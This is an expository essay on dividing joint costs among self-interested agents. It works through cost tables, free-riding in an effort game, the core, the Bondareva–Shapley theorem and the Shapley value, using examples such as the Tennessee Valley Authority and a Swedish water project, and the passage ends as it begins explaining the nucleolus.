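# Sharing the costs of teamwork among self-interested agents, once and repeatedly

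## The problem of sharing a team's costs

Cost sharing, or cost allocation, is the division of a joint task's cost among the agents who take part in it. An agent is any participant that cares about its own payoff, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. The cost may be money, in which case there is a bill to divide, or it may be time or effort, which each agent spends individually and may never appear on a bill. In both cases each agent would rather the others bore more of the cost, and the team needs a split, which is a rule or list that sets how much of the joint cost or joint result each agent gets.

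*Cost Sharing* (Kesselheim, 2021) starts with five friends who want to take a train. A single ticket costs 2 euros and a group ticket for five costs 5, so buying together halves the bill. An equal split would be 1 euro each, but that is less obviously right if one of the five has a discount card and another is not going the full distance.

The same problem arises with much larger sums. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) gives figures for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency that planned dams in the 1930s for navigation, flood control and electric power. Separate works would have cost about $163.5 million for navigation, $140.8 million for flood control and $250.1 million for power, a total of $554.4 million. A system serving all three purposes cost $412.6 million. The Authority then had to divide this cost among the three purposes, although the same dams served all of them. It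 maintained that it had relied on judgment and no single formula, but according to a 1942 account that Young cites, it had used a formula and rounded the results.

Young identifies two typical features of cost-sharing problems: the charges must cover the cost exactly, and there is no objective basis for attributing the cost to particular users. Both features are present when firms charge head-office expenses to their divisions, as 80 percent of the firms in a 1981 survey did. A current example is the electricity market, where a group of consumers jointly incurs charges when its actual use differs from its schedule. *Sharing the Gains of Aggregation* (2026) compares six ways to divide these charges among the consumers.

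### Three questions about a split

People who argue about how to split a team's costs are often asking different questions: whether the split is fair, whether some of the agents would do better to leave and work without the rest, or whether each agent will do its part once the team has agreed. A split can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Cost Sharing* (Jain and Mahdian, 2007) likewise lists individual incentives, group incentives and fairness as separate considerations.

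Fairness is the hardest to define, and Young concedes that it is partly subjective. He proposes testing empirically whether parties with diverse interests would find a principle compelling enough to voluntarily agree to apply it. The test is sensible, but it ties fairness to willingness to join, which may be one reason people conflate the two.

A fair split is not always stable. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) associates fairness with the Shapley value (an average of what each agent adds) and stability with the core (the splits that no coalition can improve on by leaving). *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* (2026) gives a small example of the conflict. Agents 1 and 2 can together produce something worth 1, and agent 3 adds nothing to any team. The paper's rule, which is fair as a procedure, works out to three quarters division by contribution and one quarter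 equal division, so agent 3 receives a twelfth. Many people may find that decent, but it leaves agents 1 and 2 with eleven twelfths between them, and they would do better to leave together and keep the whole amount.

The threat of leaving can decide whether a project happens at all. In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) estimated the cost of a joint water supply for 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden, which they grouped into six units. Six separate systems would have cost 108.61 million kronor and a joint one 83.82 million. Dividing the joint cost by population, a simple rule that is hard to dispute, would have charged Malmö and its two neighbours 34.22 million, when they could supply themselves for 20.81 million.

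The municipalities' own planning company was using population to allocate the cost of a bigger scheme, an 80-kilometre tunnel from a lake outside the region. *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a summary for officials published by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, reports that rising costs, slower growth in demand and better estimates of local water had since called that method into question. The tunnel's success depended on how many municipalities joined, and that depended on what each would have to pay.

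Whether agents do their part is a separate question from whether they accept the split. An agent may think a split fair, prefer it to anything it could get elsewhere, sign the agreement, and then do as little as possible. The Skåne figures don't address this problem, because they show only the costs of joining and of staying out, on the assumption that everyone who joins will pay.

### The cost table

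Two small examples show how these questions differ. In the first, agents A, B and C each need a job done and can do it alone, in pairs or all together. A coalition is any subset of the agents, including a single agent or the whole team. A coalition's stand-alone cost is the least it would pay to do its own part of the job without the others. The cost table lists this cost for every coalition.

| Coalition | Stand-alone cost | Members' costs if each works alone | Saving |
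|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A and B | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| A and C | 130 | 140 | 10 |
| B and C | 140 | 160 | 20 |
| A, B and C | 150 | 200 | 50 |

The total cost is lowest when all three work together. If A and B pair up and leave C alone, the three pay 170 in total, and the other two pairings bring the total to 180 and 190. So nobody disputes that the team should form. The three have a saving of 50 to share, and any split of the cost also splits that saving. If A pays 25, for example, A gets 15 of the 50.

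The shares must add up to 150. This requirement, called budget balance, means that nothing is left over and nobody outside the team makes up a shortfall. It rules out some charges that sound reasonable, such as having each agent pay only what its presence adds to the cost of serving the other two. A would then pay 10 (150 for all three minus 140 for B and C), B would pay 20 and C would pay 80, for a total of 110, which leaves 40 unpaid. Young notes that the economist's ideal of pricing at marginal cost, the cost of one more unit or user, also fails to cover the total except in very special cases.

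A pair of agents has a stand-alone cost even if they save nothing by working together. In a three-town example that Young and colleagues use, two of the towns lie on either side of the third and cannot save by building a joint plant, so their stand-alone cost as a pair is the price of two separate plants.

Filling in the table also takes a lot of work. Three agents make seven coalitions, but the number roughly doubles with each further agent, and the 18 Swedish municipalities make 262,143, which is too many water systems for engineers to cost. Young and colleagues put the municipalities into six groups based on geography and existing pipelines, which reduced the number of coalitions to 63. They warn that dividing the costs among the groups and then within each group may give a different result from dividing them directly among all 18 municipalities.

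It can even be unclear who the agents are. Young imagines a mathematician who flies from Washington to lecture in New York, Boston and Chicago. Three separate trips would cost $720, while one tour of all three cities costs $540. If there are three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago, the agents could be the three sponsors or the six lectures. Young says this depends on the context. The choice can change what each city pays, and no formula applied afterwards can settle it.

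### The effort game

In the second example nobody sends a bill. Three agents each decide whether to work or to shirk. Working costs an agent 30, in time or trouble that it bears privately. Each agent that works adds 60 to a joint result, and the team divides that result by shares fixed in advance. If *k* agents work, an agent with share *s* ends up with

payoff = *s* × 60*k* − 30 if it works, or *s* × 60*k* if it shirks.

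The shares sum to 1, which is budget balance again, now for a result instead of a cost.

With equal shares, each agent receives one third of the result. If all three work, the result is 180, so each receives 60 and is 30 better off after subtracting its own effort. If all three shirk, each gets 0. If two work and one shirks, the result is 120 and each receives 40. The shirker keeps all 40, while each worker is 10 better off after subtracting its effort.

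No agent can hand part of its 30 to another, but the shares of the result still determine how heavy each agent's net burden is. Suppose the shares are a half, a third and a sixth, and all three agents work. They receive 90, 60 and 30, and after the cost of effort they keep 60, 30 and 0. The agent with the sixth has worked as hard as the others and gained nothing. With a share of one tenth, an agent would receive 18 and end up 12 worse off than if there had been no team.

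The standard test of whether the agents will work is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own. With equal shares, all three working is not a Nash equilibrium, because any one of them can raise its payoff from 30 to 40 by shirking. Economists call this free-riding, enjoying the joint result while leaving its cost to others.

*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) points out that Nash equilibrium resembles stability against coalitions. A split is stable against coalitions if no group gains by leaving together, and a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating alone. But the deviations differ in more than the number of agents involved. A dissatisfied group in the cost table gives up the joint facility and pays for its own, while a shirker in the effort game stays on the team and collects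 its share.

An equilibrium need not be good for anyone in it. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, shared by Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler gave trade wars and excessive pollution as examples of individually rational choices that lead to collective irrationality.

The effort game simplifies a model from Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In that model, as Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) presents it, each agent chooses any amount of effort, the team's reward rises with everyone's effort, and agents can observe only the total reward. A sharing rule sets each agent's payment for every possible total, and the payments must add up to that total (a balanced budget). An agent's payoff is its payment minus the cost of its own effort. The effort game keeps this payoff and the balanced budget, but agents choose only whether to make an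 effort, and they share the reward in fixed fractions.

### Agreements that bind and agreements that may not

The two examples belong to different branches of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Nash distinguished the two branches in the early 1950s (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). In a cooperative game the agents can make enforceable agreements, so the theory can focus on which agreement they should or would make. Agents in a non-cooperative game cannot bind themselves in this way. Despite the name, they may still cooperate, but their cooperation has to be "self-enforced", in the words of Econlib's biography of Nash, which means that working together must be in each agent's own interest.

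The cost table is a cooperative game. If A, B and C agree on a split of 150, we assume that each will pay its share because a contract, a court or a regulator enforces the agreement. That assumption is fair for municipalities financing a waterworks, but much less so for three colleagues writing a report together, since no court will measure each colleague's effort. The effort game is non-cooperative. It has no outside enforcement, so we can use it to study whether the agents would do their part anyway.

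Either example alone would mislead someone who has to choose a split. Even if the cost table shows that a division is fair and that no coalition would rather leave, the agents may not do the work. The effort game can show which divisions keep the agents working, but it doesn't measure whether those divisions are fair.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, game theorists at first developed the two branches as almost separate disciplines, and interest shifted towards the non-cooperative branch only in the 1970s. One way to combine them is the biform game, which *Transforming Strategic Games into Biform Games* (2025) applies to investment in green technology. The agents first choose their actions separately, with no binding agreement, and a cooperative rule then divides whatever those actions make possible. The agents know the rule when they choose, so it affects their choices. A division that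 looks fair for a given result may therefore discourage the work that would have produced a larger result.

### Once or many times

Everything so far concerns a one-shot game, which the agents play only once. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game over many rounds, and each can base its choice on what the others did in earlier rounds. An agent that shirks in one round may therefore be worse off in later ones.

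How much an agent has to lose depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 30 in the next round counts as 27 now, and the same payoff one round later counts as 24.3. A payoff of 30 in every round, starting now and continuing forever, is then worth 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300. If δ is 0.5, it is worth only 60.

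Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Repeated Games*, interpret the discount factor δ in two ways. An agent may be impatient and care less about later rounds, or it may care about them just as much but expect the game to stop after any round with probability 1 − δ. The analysis is the same either way, and when both apply, the two factors are multiplied. For example, an agent that values the next round at 0.95 of this one and believes it has a 0.9 chance of happening has a δ of 0.855. An agent can therefore have a low δ without being short-sighted, as a patient contractor does on a project that may lose its funding next month.

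When agents work together repeatedly, it also matters what they can observe of one another's past actions and how much of it they remember. Observing these actions is called monitoring. An agent that sees and remembers nothing of earlier rounds can't respond to them, so it enters the tenth round in the same position as the first.

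## Testing equal and proportional splits against the option to leave

Teams often split a bill equally or in proportion to something. These simple rules need little information and are easy to explain, but some agents may pay more than they would elsewhere. The cost table shows when this happens. Alone, A would pay 40, B would pay 60 and C would pay 100. Together, they would pay 150 in total.

### Equal shares, equal savings and equal discounts

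Under the equal split, each agent pays the total divided by the number of agents, which is 50 here. Anyone can check the calculation, and it requires no estimate of what the agents would have paid alone. This is an advantage when the sums are small or the agents are similar. Equal shares are harder to defend when the agents need different things from the project. In an example from UCSB's *Game Theory Lecture #7*, four towns draw electricity from one source along shared lines. The first town on the route needs only the first line, but with equal shares it would pay part of the cost of every line.

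Another way to treat agents equally is to divide the saving equally instead of the cost, so that each agent pays its stand-alone cost minus an equal share of the saving. The team saves 50, so each agent's share is 16.67, and A, B and C pay 23.33, 43.33 and 83.33. *Cost Allocation: An Application of Fair Division* (2001), an article for mathematics teachers, makes a case for this split when two towns share a sewage plant, and reports that students who negotiate a settlement often find it the most appealing.

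The argument for equal savings is strongest with two agents. A and B save 30 by working together and lose all of it if either withdraws, so they contribute equally to the saving. An equal split saves each of them 15, so A pays 25 and B pays 45. In a team of three, the agents may not be equally necessary. A, B and C together save 50, but A and B would still save 30 without C, while A and C would save only 10 without B. An equal split doesn't reflect this difference, and it would give a full share even to an agent whose presence saves nothing.

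A proportional split sets shares in proportion to some measure of the agents. When the measure is stand-alone cost, the formula in Chau and Elbassioni (2015), in *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy*, is

payment = agent's stand-alone cost × team's cost / sum of the members' stand-alone costs.

A proportional split gives every agent the same percentage discount. The team's cost of 150 is 75 percent of the 200 the agents would pay in total if each worked alone, so A pays 30, B pays 45 and C pays 75. An agent that would pay more alone saves more, so C saves 25 and A saves 10. With equal savings, A would get 42 percent off and C only 17 percent. People who disagree about these two splits usually disagree about whether agents have equal claims to the saving or claims in proportion to the money they bring.

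Unlike equal shares, both splits guarantee that no single agent pays more than it would alone, as long as the team saves anything.

### Proportional to what?

A team that agrees to split costs proportionally must still choose what the payments should be proportional to. Suppose that A, B and C share a facility that costs 150, and that C uses it three times as much as A or B but has only half as much money as either. A and B each pay 30 and C pays 90 if payments are proportional to use, but A and B each pay 60 and C pays 30 if they are proportional to means.

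An equal split is similarly incomplete until the team decides what to count. In Young's example of a travelling mathematician, Boston pays $180 if the $540 fare is divided equally among the three sponsors, but $270 if it is divided equally among the six lectures, because Boston sponsors three of them.

Each measure has its own justification. Stand-alone cost is the expense an agent avoids by joining, use reflects how much of the facility the agent takes up, and means reflect what it can afford. Benefit may come closest to what people mean by a fair charge, but it is hard to estimate. Young and colleagues suggest that a rough proxy for benefit, such as population, can be more persuasive than an estimate of benefit, because people dispute the numbers less.

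A cost split based on undisputed numbers can still be bad, as the split by population was for Malmö, and charging by use does not avoid the problem. In the three-town example of Young and colleagues, the largest town could build its own plant for $6.5 million, but its share of a joint plant would be $7.1 million by population and $7.4 million by use.

Agents can also manipulate the measure on which a split is based. In *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005) look for rules under which no group can change its total by shifting claims, use or some other characteristic among its members. In their example, a bankrupt firm has 6 left for three creditors with claims of 1, 3 and 3. One well-known rule pays all creditors the same amount but never more than their claim, so they get 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit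 of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3. Each creditor then gets 2, so the first two together get 4 instead of 3.5.

This trick doesn't work with a proportional split, because a group's total depends only on the sum of its claims. It also doesn't work with equal shares, equal savings, or mixtures of equal and proportional shares. But Ju and colleagues prove that for three or more agents, only the proportional split prevents it while dividing the full amount, making no share negative and assigning nothing to an agent whose claim or use is zero.

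That is a good argument for charging by use. It is a weaker argument for charging by stand-alone cost, because the stand-alone cost of a merged group generally isn't the sum of its members' stand-alone costs. If A and B register as one agent, their stand-alone cost falls from a combined 100 to 70. Their proportional share then falls from 75 to 150 × 70/170 = 61.76, and C pays the difference. Merging saves them even more under equal shares, since they pay 75 as one of two agents instead of 100 as two of three.

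An agent can also gain by splitting itself in two. Suppose the team divides a saving of 50 equally among three members, and C registers as two branches with stand-alone costs of 50 each. The team now splits the saving four ways, so C receives two shares of 12.50, or 25 in total, instead of 16.67.

Benefits are the easiest measure to misreport, because often only the agent knows them. Suppose a team splits a cost of 150 in proportion to reported benefits. If all three agents truthfully report 100, each pays 50, but if A alone reports 50 instead, it pays only 30. Young warns that agents have a reason to misreport whenever doing so lowers their charge. In a chapter of Young's book, Theodore Groves studies a firm that charges its divisions for a shared service without knowing how much they want it. He proves that no method can at once cover the cost exactly, lead the divisions to report truthfully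 and arrive at the best level of service.

### The core

An agent that dislikes its share can also leave, alone or with others. A split is in the core if the shares add up to the total cost and no coalition pays more than its stand-alone cost. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the payments of A, B and C, the cost table gives these conditions:

- *a* ≤ 40, *b* ≤ 60, *c* ≤ 100
- *a* + *b* ≤ 70, *a* + *c* ≤ 130, *b* + *c* ≤ 140
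- *a* + *b* + *c* = 150

The equal split fails because A would pay 50 but could do its job alone for 40. Under the split in proportion to stand-alone cost, no agent pays more than it would alone, but A and B together would pay 75 and could work as a pair for 70.

| Split | A | B | C | A and B together | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | No, A pays 40 alone |
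| Equal savings | 23.33 | 43.33 | 83.33 | 66.67 | Yes |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 30 | 45 | 75 | 75 | No, A and B pay 70 as a pair |
| Proportional to use (1 : 1 : 3) | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | Yes |
| Proportional to means (2 : 2 : 1) | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 | No, A pays 40 alone |

The two splits that pass do so because of these particular numbers. If A and B could do their jobs together for 60 instead of 70, equal savings would also fail, because the pair would still pay 66.67.

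Subtracting each pair's limit from the total gives the least the third agent must pay. A and B together pay at most 70, so C pays at least 80. A and C pay at most 130, so B pays at least 20. B and C pay at most 140, so A pays at least 10. With the upper limits, these minimums define the core as every split of 150 in which A pays between 10 and 40, B between 20 and 60, and C between 80 and 100. Because the total is fixed, each agent's payment restricts the others'. If B pays 60, for example, A and C must pay exactly their minimums of 10 and 80.

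Each minimum equals what the agent adds to the cost of serving the other two. Young calls the upper limits the stand-alone cost test and the lower limits the incremental cost test, and notes that the two are equivalent when the shares cover the full cost. If a coalition pays less than it adds, the rest of the team must pay more than its own stand-alone cost. In the split proportional to stand-alone cost, C pays 75 although it adds 80, so A and B subsidise C by 5 and would save that amount by leaving together.

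Subsidies of this kind can be large. In the Swedish water study, Ängelholm and its four neighbours would have paid 10.13 million kronor if costs were split by population, although including them added 17.36 million to the total. Young and colleagues argue that the objection to subsidies holds even if participation is compulsory, so the core matters to a regulator as well as to agents who are free to leave.

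Young quotes a 1942 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority by Joseph Ransmeier, who proposed that no purpose, or combination of purposes, should bear more than the cost of a separate project for it. Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley developed the same idea in game theory in the 1950s, as the core.

Departures can also harm those who stay. *An Application of Game Theory* argues that an overcharged division may buy the service outside and report a saving while the company as a whole loses. The company accountants it describes believed that misallocating costs only moved profit from one class of business to another. Suppose A, B and C are divisions of a firm that charges them equal shares. A saves 10 by buying outside for 40, but serving B and C still costs 140, so the firm spends 180 instead of 150.

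A split that favours one agent can still leave that agent paying more if it drives the others away. When shares are proportional to stand-alone cost, C pays only 75, but A and B together pay 5 more than they would as a pair. If they leave for that reason, C pays 100, so C would have done better to offer 80 at the start and cover the extra 5.

### When every split fails

Some cost tables have no core split. Suppose three identical agents would each pay 60 alone, while any pair would pay 70 in total and the full team 120. The full team is still the cheapest arrangement, because a pair and a single agent would pay 130 in total. With equal shares each agent pays 40, so any pair pays 80 and could save 10 by leaving.

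Unequal shares don't help, because each pair must still pay at most 70. Adding the conditions for the three pairs counts every agent twice, so 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≤ 210. The agents can therefore pay at most 105 of the 120, which leaves 15 unpaid. Young uses the same argument for costs of 6, 7 and 11.

When the core is empty, some group can always improve on the current agreement. If A and B leave and pay 35 each, C has to pay 60. C can then offer A a partnership in which A pays 30 and C pays 40, and both are better off. B then has to pay 60 and can make a similar offer to A or C.

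The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s, gives a general test. Assign each coalition a weight of zero or more, so that for every agent the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. Weights with this property are called balanced. The core is non-empty if and only if every balanced set of weights satisfies

sum of (weight × stand-alone cost) over all coalitions ≥ cost of the whole team.

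For the three identical agents, we give each pair a weight of one half and every other coalition a weight of zero. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so its weights add up to 1. The weighted cost is ½ × (70 + 70 + 70) = 105, which is less than 120, so the core is empty.

If a core split exists, the costs must pass the test. In a core split, no coalition's members together pay more than its stand-alone cost. When each coalition's total payment is multiplied by its weight and the results are added, every agent's payment counts exactly once. The sum is therefore the cost of the whole team, and it can't exceed the weighted sum of the stand-alone costs. The converse, that a core split exists whenever the costs pass the test, follows from the theory of linear programming.

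With three agents, there are only five sets of weights to check. In the cost table, all three working alone gives 200, the three ways of pairing two agents while the third works alone give 170, 180 and 190, and the three pairs weighted at one half each give 170. All five totals are above the joint cost of 150. The joint cost could rise as high as 170 without emptying the core, and at 170 the only core split would be 30, 40 and 100.

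A cost overrun can quickly narrow the range of core splits. At the Tennessee Valley Authority's joint cost of $412.6 million, a core split could have charged navigation anything from $45.2 million to $163.5 million. Young imagines an overrun that raises the joint cost to $515 million while the other costs stay the same. The range then shrinks to $147.6 million to $163.5 million.

When the agents are identical, comparing costs per head is enough to tell whether the core is empty. It is empty if some smaller coalition has a lower cost per head than the full team, as in the example, where the cost per head is 60 alone, 35 in a pair and 40 in the full team. Young and colleagues give a similar example with seven users who save 63 together. However they divide this saving, some group of five gets at most 45, but five users could save 48 on their own. As the group gets larger, savings in this example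 grow faster at first and then more slowly, which Young and colleagues think may be the more typical pattern.

Shapley proved in 1971 that the core is never empty if an agent's added cost never rises as the group it joins grows. The cost table meets this condition. For example, A costs 40 by itself, adds 10 to B's cost or 30 to C's, and adds 10 to the cost of B and C together. The costs of the three identical agents do not meet it, because the second agent adds 10 and the third adds 50.

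How often the core is empty depends on the problem. In *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026) divide credit for AI-generated content among the creators whose work a model drew on, and they report that a core split rarely exists. If the result is either a success or a failure, a core split exists only when at least one creator is indispensable. For example, if any two of three web pages are enough to answer a question, there is no core split.

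### Ways to hold the team together

One remedy is to charge a fee to any coalition that leaves. The least core is the set of splits that no coalition would want to leave under the smallest fee that makes such a split possible. In the 60/70/120 example this fee is 10, because with equal shares a pair pays 80 inside the team and would pay 70 + 10 outside it. No other split works with this fee.

If the fee is high enough to stop agents from leaving, nobody pays it. It can be an exit clause in a contract or the ordinary trouble of finding new partners and starting again. If that trouble is already equivalent to a fee of 10 or more for a pair, equal shares will hold without any formal penalty, even though the core is empty.

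The split depends on how the fee is calculated. Young and colleagues compare a fixed fee per coalition, a fee per departing member and a fee proportional to the coalition's saving. They also apply the fees to problems that do have core splits, where the fee becomes a reward for leaving and narrows the choice among them. In their three-town example, the middle town pays $3.67 million with the fixed fee, $3.4 million with the fee per member and $2.6 million with the proportional fee.

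In practice the least core also depends on estimates, since nobody has seen what most coalitions would cost or produce. Harris and colleagues construct a case in which the estimates are wrong for only a tiny fraction of coalitions, yet the smallest possible shortfall appears to be half of the total value when it is really zero. Their method starts with a few coalitions, finds a split, searches for a coalition that gets too little and adds that coalition to the list, so it doesn't need to estimate every coalition. In a test on crediting web sources, a version that used a language model for the search approximated the least core with about a tenth of the model calls that other methods needed.

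An outsider can also pay the team to stay together. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) define the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment, made only if the whole team stays, that makes the core non-empty. For the three identical agents, this payment is 15. Each agent then pays 35, and no pair can do better by leaving. The split is no longer budget balanced, because the agents' own payments don't cover the team's full cost.

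The full team costs only 10 less than a pair and a single agent, so a subsidy of 15 is more than the agents save by staying together. The outsider therefore needs its own reason to pay, as a government might have if it wanted a single water system.

Bachrach and colleagues show that stability can cost far more than this. They study games where coalitions create value instead of incurring costs, and where two separate coalitions never lose value by joining. With *n* agents, the cost of stability in these games is at most √*n* − 1 times the value of the full team, or nine times that value for 100 agents. Some games with large teams come close to this limit.

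The agents may instead settle for smaller teams. In the 60/70/120 example, these teams are unstable if the agents can bargain freely over shares, because the agent left out can always make one of the others a better offer. A fixed rule can prevent this. If every group must divide its cost equally, A and B can pair up and pay 35 each while C pays 60. C can't offer A a lower share, since A would also pay 35 in a pair with C. The arrangement is stable, but it costs 130 in total instead of 120.

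Chau and Elbassioni study this kind of arrangement among people who share hotel rooms, taxi rides or travel passes in groups of at most *K*. They find that a stable arrangement always exists if all groups split costs equally, or if all split them in proportion to stand-alone cost. In the worst case, the ratio of the stable arrangement's total cost to the lowest possible cost grows only with the logarithm of *K*. If groups charge by use, a stable arrangement may not exist, and without further conditions the ratio can grow in proportion to *K*.

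A fixed rule can also break up a team even when some ways of splitting its costs are in the core. In the cost table, A and B as a pair pay 35 each under equal shares, or 28 and 42 in proportion to their stand-alone costs. Under either rule, both pay less than they would in the full team, so they leave, and C pays 100 alone. The total cost is then 170 instead of 150. If the team could have agreed to split the savings equally, it would have stayed together and saved the extra 20.

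### How uneven a core split can be

A core split protects every coalition from subsidising the others, which is a reasonable part of fairness, but it can still divide the savings very unequally. In one core split of the cost table, A pays 10, B pays 60 and C pays 80. B gains nothing from joining, while A saves three quarters of its stand-alone cost. In another, A pays 30, B pays 20 and C pays 100, so B saves 40 and C saves nothing.

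The core can require an extreme result. Suppose that 1,000 agents each own a left shoe, 1,001 agents each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for 10 euros. The team can sell 1,000 pairs for 10,000 euros, even if any one owner of a right shoe leaves. If that owner received anything, the others would do better by leaving that owner out. So in the core, every owner of a right shoe gets nothing and every owner of a left shoe gets the full 10 euros. With one more left shoe, an equal split of each pair's 10 euros would also be in the core. A single shoe seems unlikely to change what is fair by that much.

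A split outside the core may also be fair. If C is poor, A and B may willingly pay more than their stand-alone costs, and the cost table doesn't record that willingness. The Swedish municipalities eventually chose to pay by population, even though that split fails the core test. Young and colleagues attribute this choice to a lack of the information needed for a more equitable method. They consider a simple proportional rule defensible when people accept its measure as fair and trust the numbers. The risk is that a large member later works out what it could have paid alone.

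The core can exclude equal shares and still allow a split that divides the savings unevenly, as the example of the four towns on the power line shows. The lines cost 500 from the source to the first town, 300 from there to the second, and 200 and 400 from the second town to the third and fourth. The total is 1,400, and equal shares of 350 are not in the core, because the first three towns would pay 1,050 and could connect themselves for 1,000. If each town pays for the line that leads to it, the shares are 500, 300, 200 and 400, which is a split in the core. But the first town then saves nothing, because it pays its full stand-alone cost for a line that all four use, while the third and fourth towns save 800 each.

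UCSB considers this split hard to call fair, and notes that the first town could threaten to leave unless it gets a discount. If the towns instead divide the cost of each line equally among those that use it, they pay 125, 225, 425 and 625. Both splits are in the core, so the option to leave gives no reason to prefer either.

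## Choosing one split by the Shapley value or the nucleolus

The cost table has many core splits, so a team that wants a single split needs a further rule. The best-known rules are the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, and the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler published in 1969. The Shapley value charges each agent the cost it adds on average. The nucleolus gives as much as possible to the coalition that gains least from the team.

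### Averaging over orders of arrival

Suppose the agents join one at a time, and each pays what it adds to the cost of those already there. If they join in the order A, B, C, then A pays 40, B pays 30 and C pays 80. These payments cover the full cost of 150, but they depend on the order, since A would pay only 10 if it joined last. An agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders.

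| Order of arrival | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 23.33 | 38.33 | 88.33 |

This split is in the core because every agent and every pair pays less than it would on its own. The pairs pay 61.67, 111.67 and 126.67, against stand-alone costs of 70, 130 and 140.

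A shorter calculation groups the orders by who is already there when an agent arrives. In a team of *n*, the agent's payment is the sum, over every coalition *S* it could join, of

*s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*! × (cost of *S* with the agent − cost of *S* without it),

where *s* is the number of agents in *S*, and *s*! means *s* × (*s* − 1) × … × 1, with 0! = 1. A arrives first or last with probability one third each, and finds only B or only C there with probability one sixth each. Its payment is 40/3 + 10/6 + 30/6 + 10/3 = 23.33.

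The arrival orders behind the Shapley value are hypothetical, but some teams do form one agent at a time. Charging each newcomer exactly the cost it adds may then reward waiting. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cost Sharing*, give the example of a shirt factory whose unit cost falls as more customers buy, so customers wait for others to buy first. Their method splits the total cost into all-or-nothing costs. For each of these, it rearranges the arrival order and charges the agent that triggers the cost in the new order. No agent can lower its payment by arriving later, and no agent's payment rises when others join. If all arrival orders are equally likely, each agent's expected payment is its Shapley value. They prove that the method has these properties whenever adding an agent never lowers a coalition's cost.

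### The axioms

Shapley also showed that only one rule meets a short list of requirements, or axioms. For costs, they are:

- Budget balance: the payments add up to the full cost.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same cost to every coalition pay the same.
- Null agents: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition's cost pays nothing.
- Additivity: if a job has two parts, each with its own cost table, splitting the parts separately gives the same total payments as splitting the combined bill.

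Alternatives to the Shapley value most often drop the null-agent axiom. Suppose a fourth agent can use the facility of A, B and C without adding to its cost. Under the Shapley value, the fourth agent pays nothing, however much it benefits, and the other three may well object. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) describes several alternatives that change this axiom and keep the others, including a family of rules that mix the Shapley value with an equal split.

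Additivity has more to do with bookkeeping than with fairness. Shubik (1984), in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, recalls suggesting in 1962 that firms could use Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions for assigning costs internally. Additivity is useful for this because the payments don't depend on how accountants divide the total cost into items.

For example, suppose that 30 of the 150 pays for a road that A and B both need and C does not. A and B split the cost of the road and pay 15 each. The other 120 has this cost table: 10 for A, 30 for B, 100 for C, 40 for A and B, 100 for A and C, and 110 for B and C. The Shapley value for this table is 8.33 for A, 23.33 for B and 88.33 for C. Adding the payments for the road gives 23.33, 38.33 and 88.33, the same split as before.

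For a team that finds additivity unconvincing, Young showed that a single requirement, strong monotonicity, can replace both additivity and the null-agent axiom in deriving the Shapley value. It requires that if the cost table changes so that an agent adds no more than before to the cost of any coalition, that agent must not pay more. This is easier to defend than additivity to a division manager who has just cut costs.

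*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms single out the Shapley value even if they hold only for tables built by adding and subtracting the team's own table and those of its coalitions, so a team with one bill need not consider how a rule treats unrelated bills.

### When the Shapley value falls outside the core

The Shapley value is in the core whenever an agent's added cost never rises as the group it joins grows. In any order of arrival, each member of a coalition joins the members who arrived before it, and perhaps outsiders too, so it adds no more cost than if only the coalition were arriving. Together the members therefore pay no more than their stand-alone cost. So every row of the table of orders is a core split, and so is the average of the rows, which is the Shapley value.

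A cost overrun can break this condition. Suppose the joint cost rises from 150 to 165 and nothing else changes. C now adds 95 to the cost of A and B, but only 90 to the cost of A alone. The Shapley value spreads the extra 15 equally, so the agents pay 28.33, 43.33 and 93.33. A and B together pay 71.67, but would pay only 70 if they left. Other splits, such as 28, 40 and 97, are still in the core. The Shapley value here is outside the core once the joint cost exceeds 162.50, although the core is empty only above 170.

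### The nucleolus, step by step

A coalition's saving is its stand-alone cost minus what its members pay. The nucleolus is the split that makes the smallest saving of any coalition as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This comparison leaves out the whole team, because its members always pay exactly its cost.

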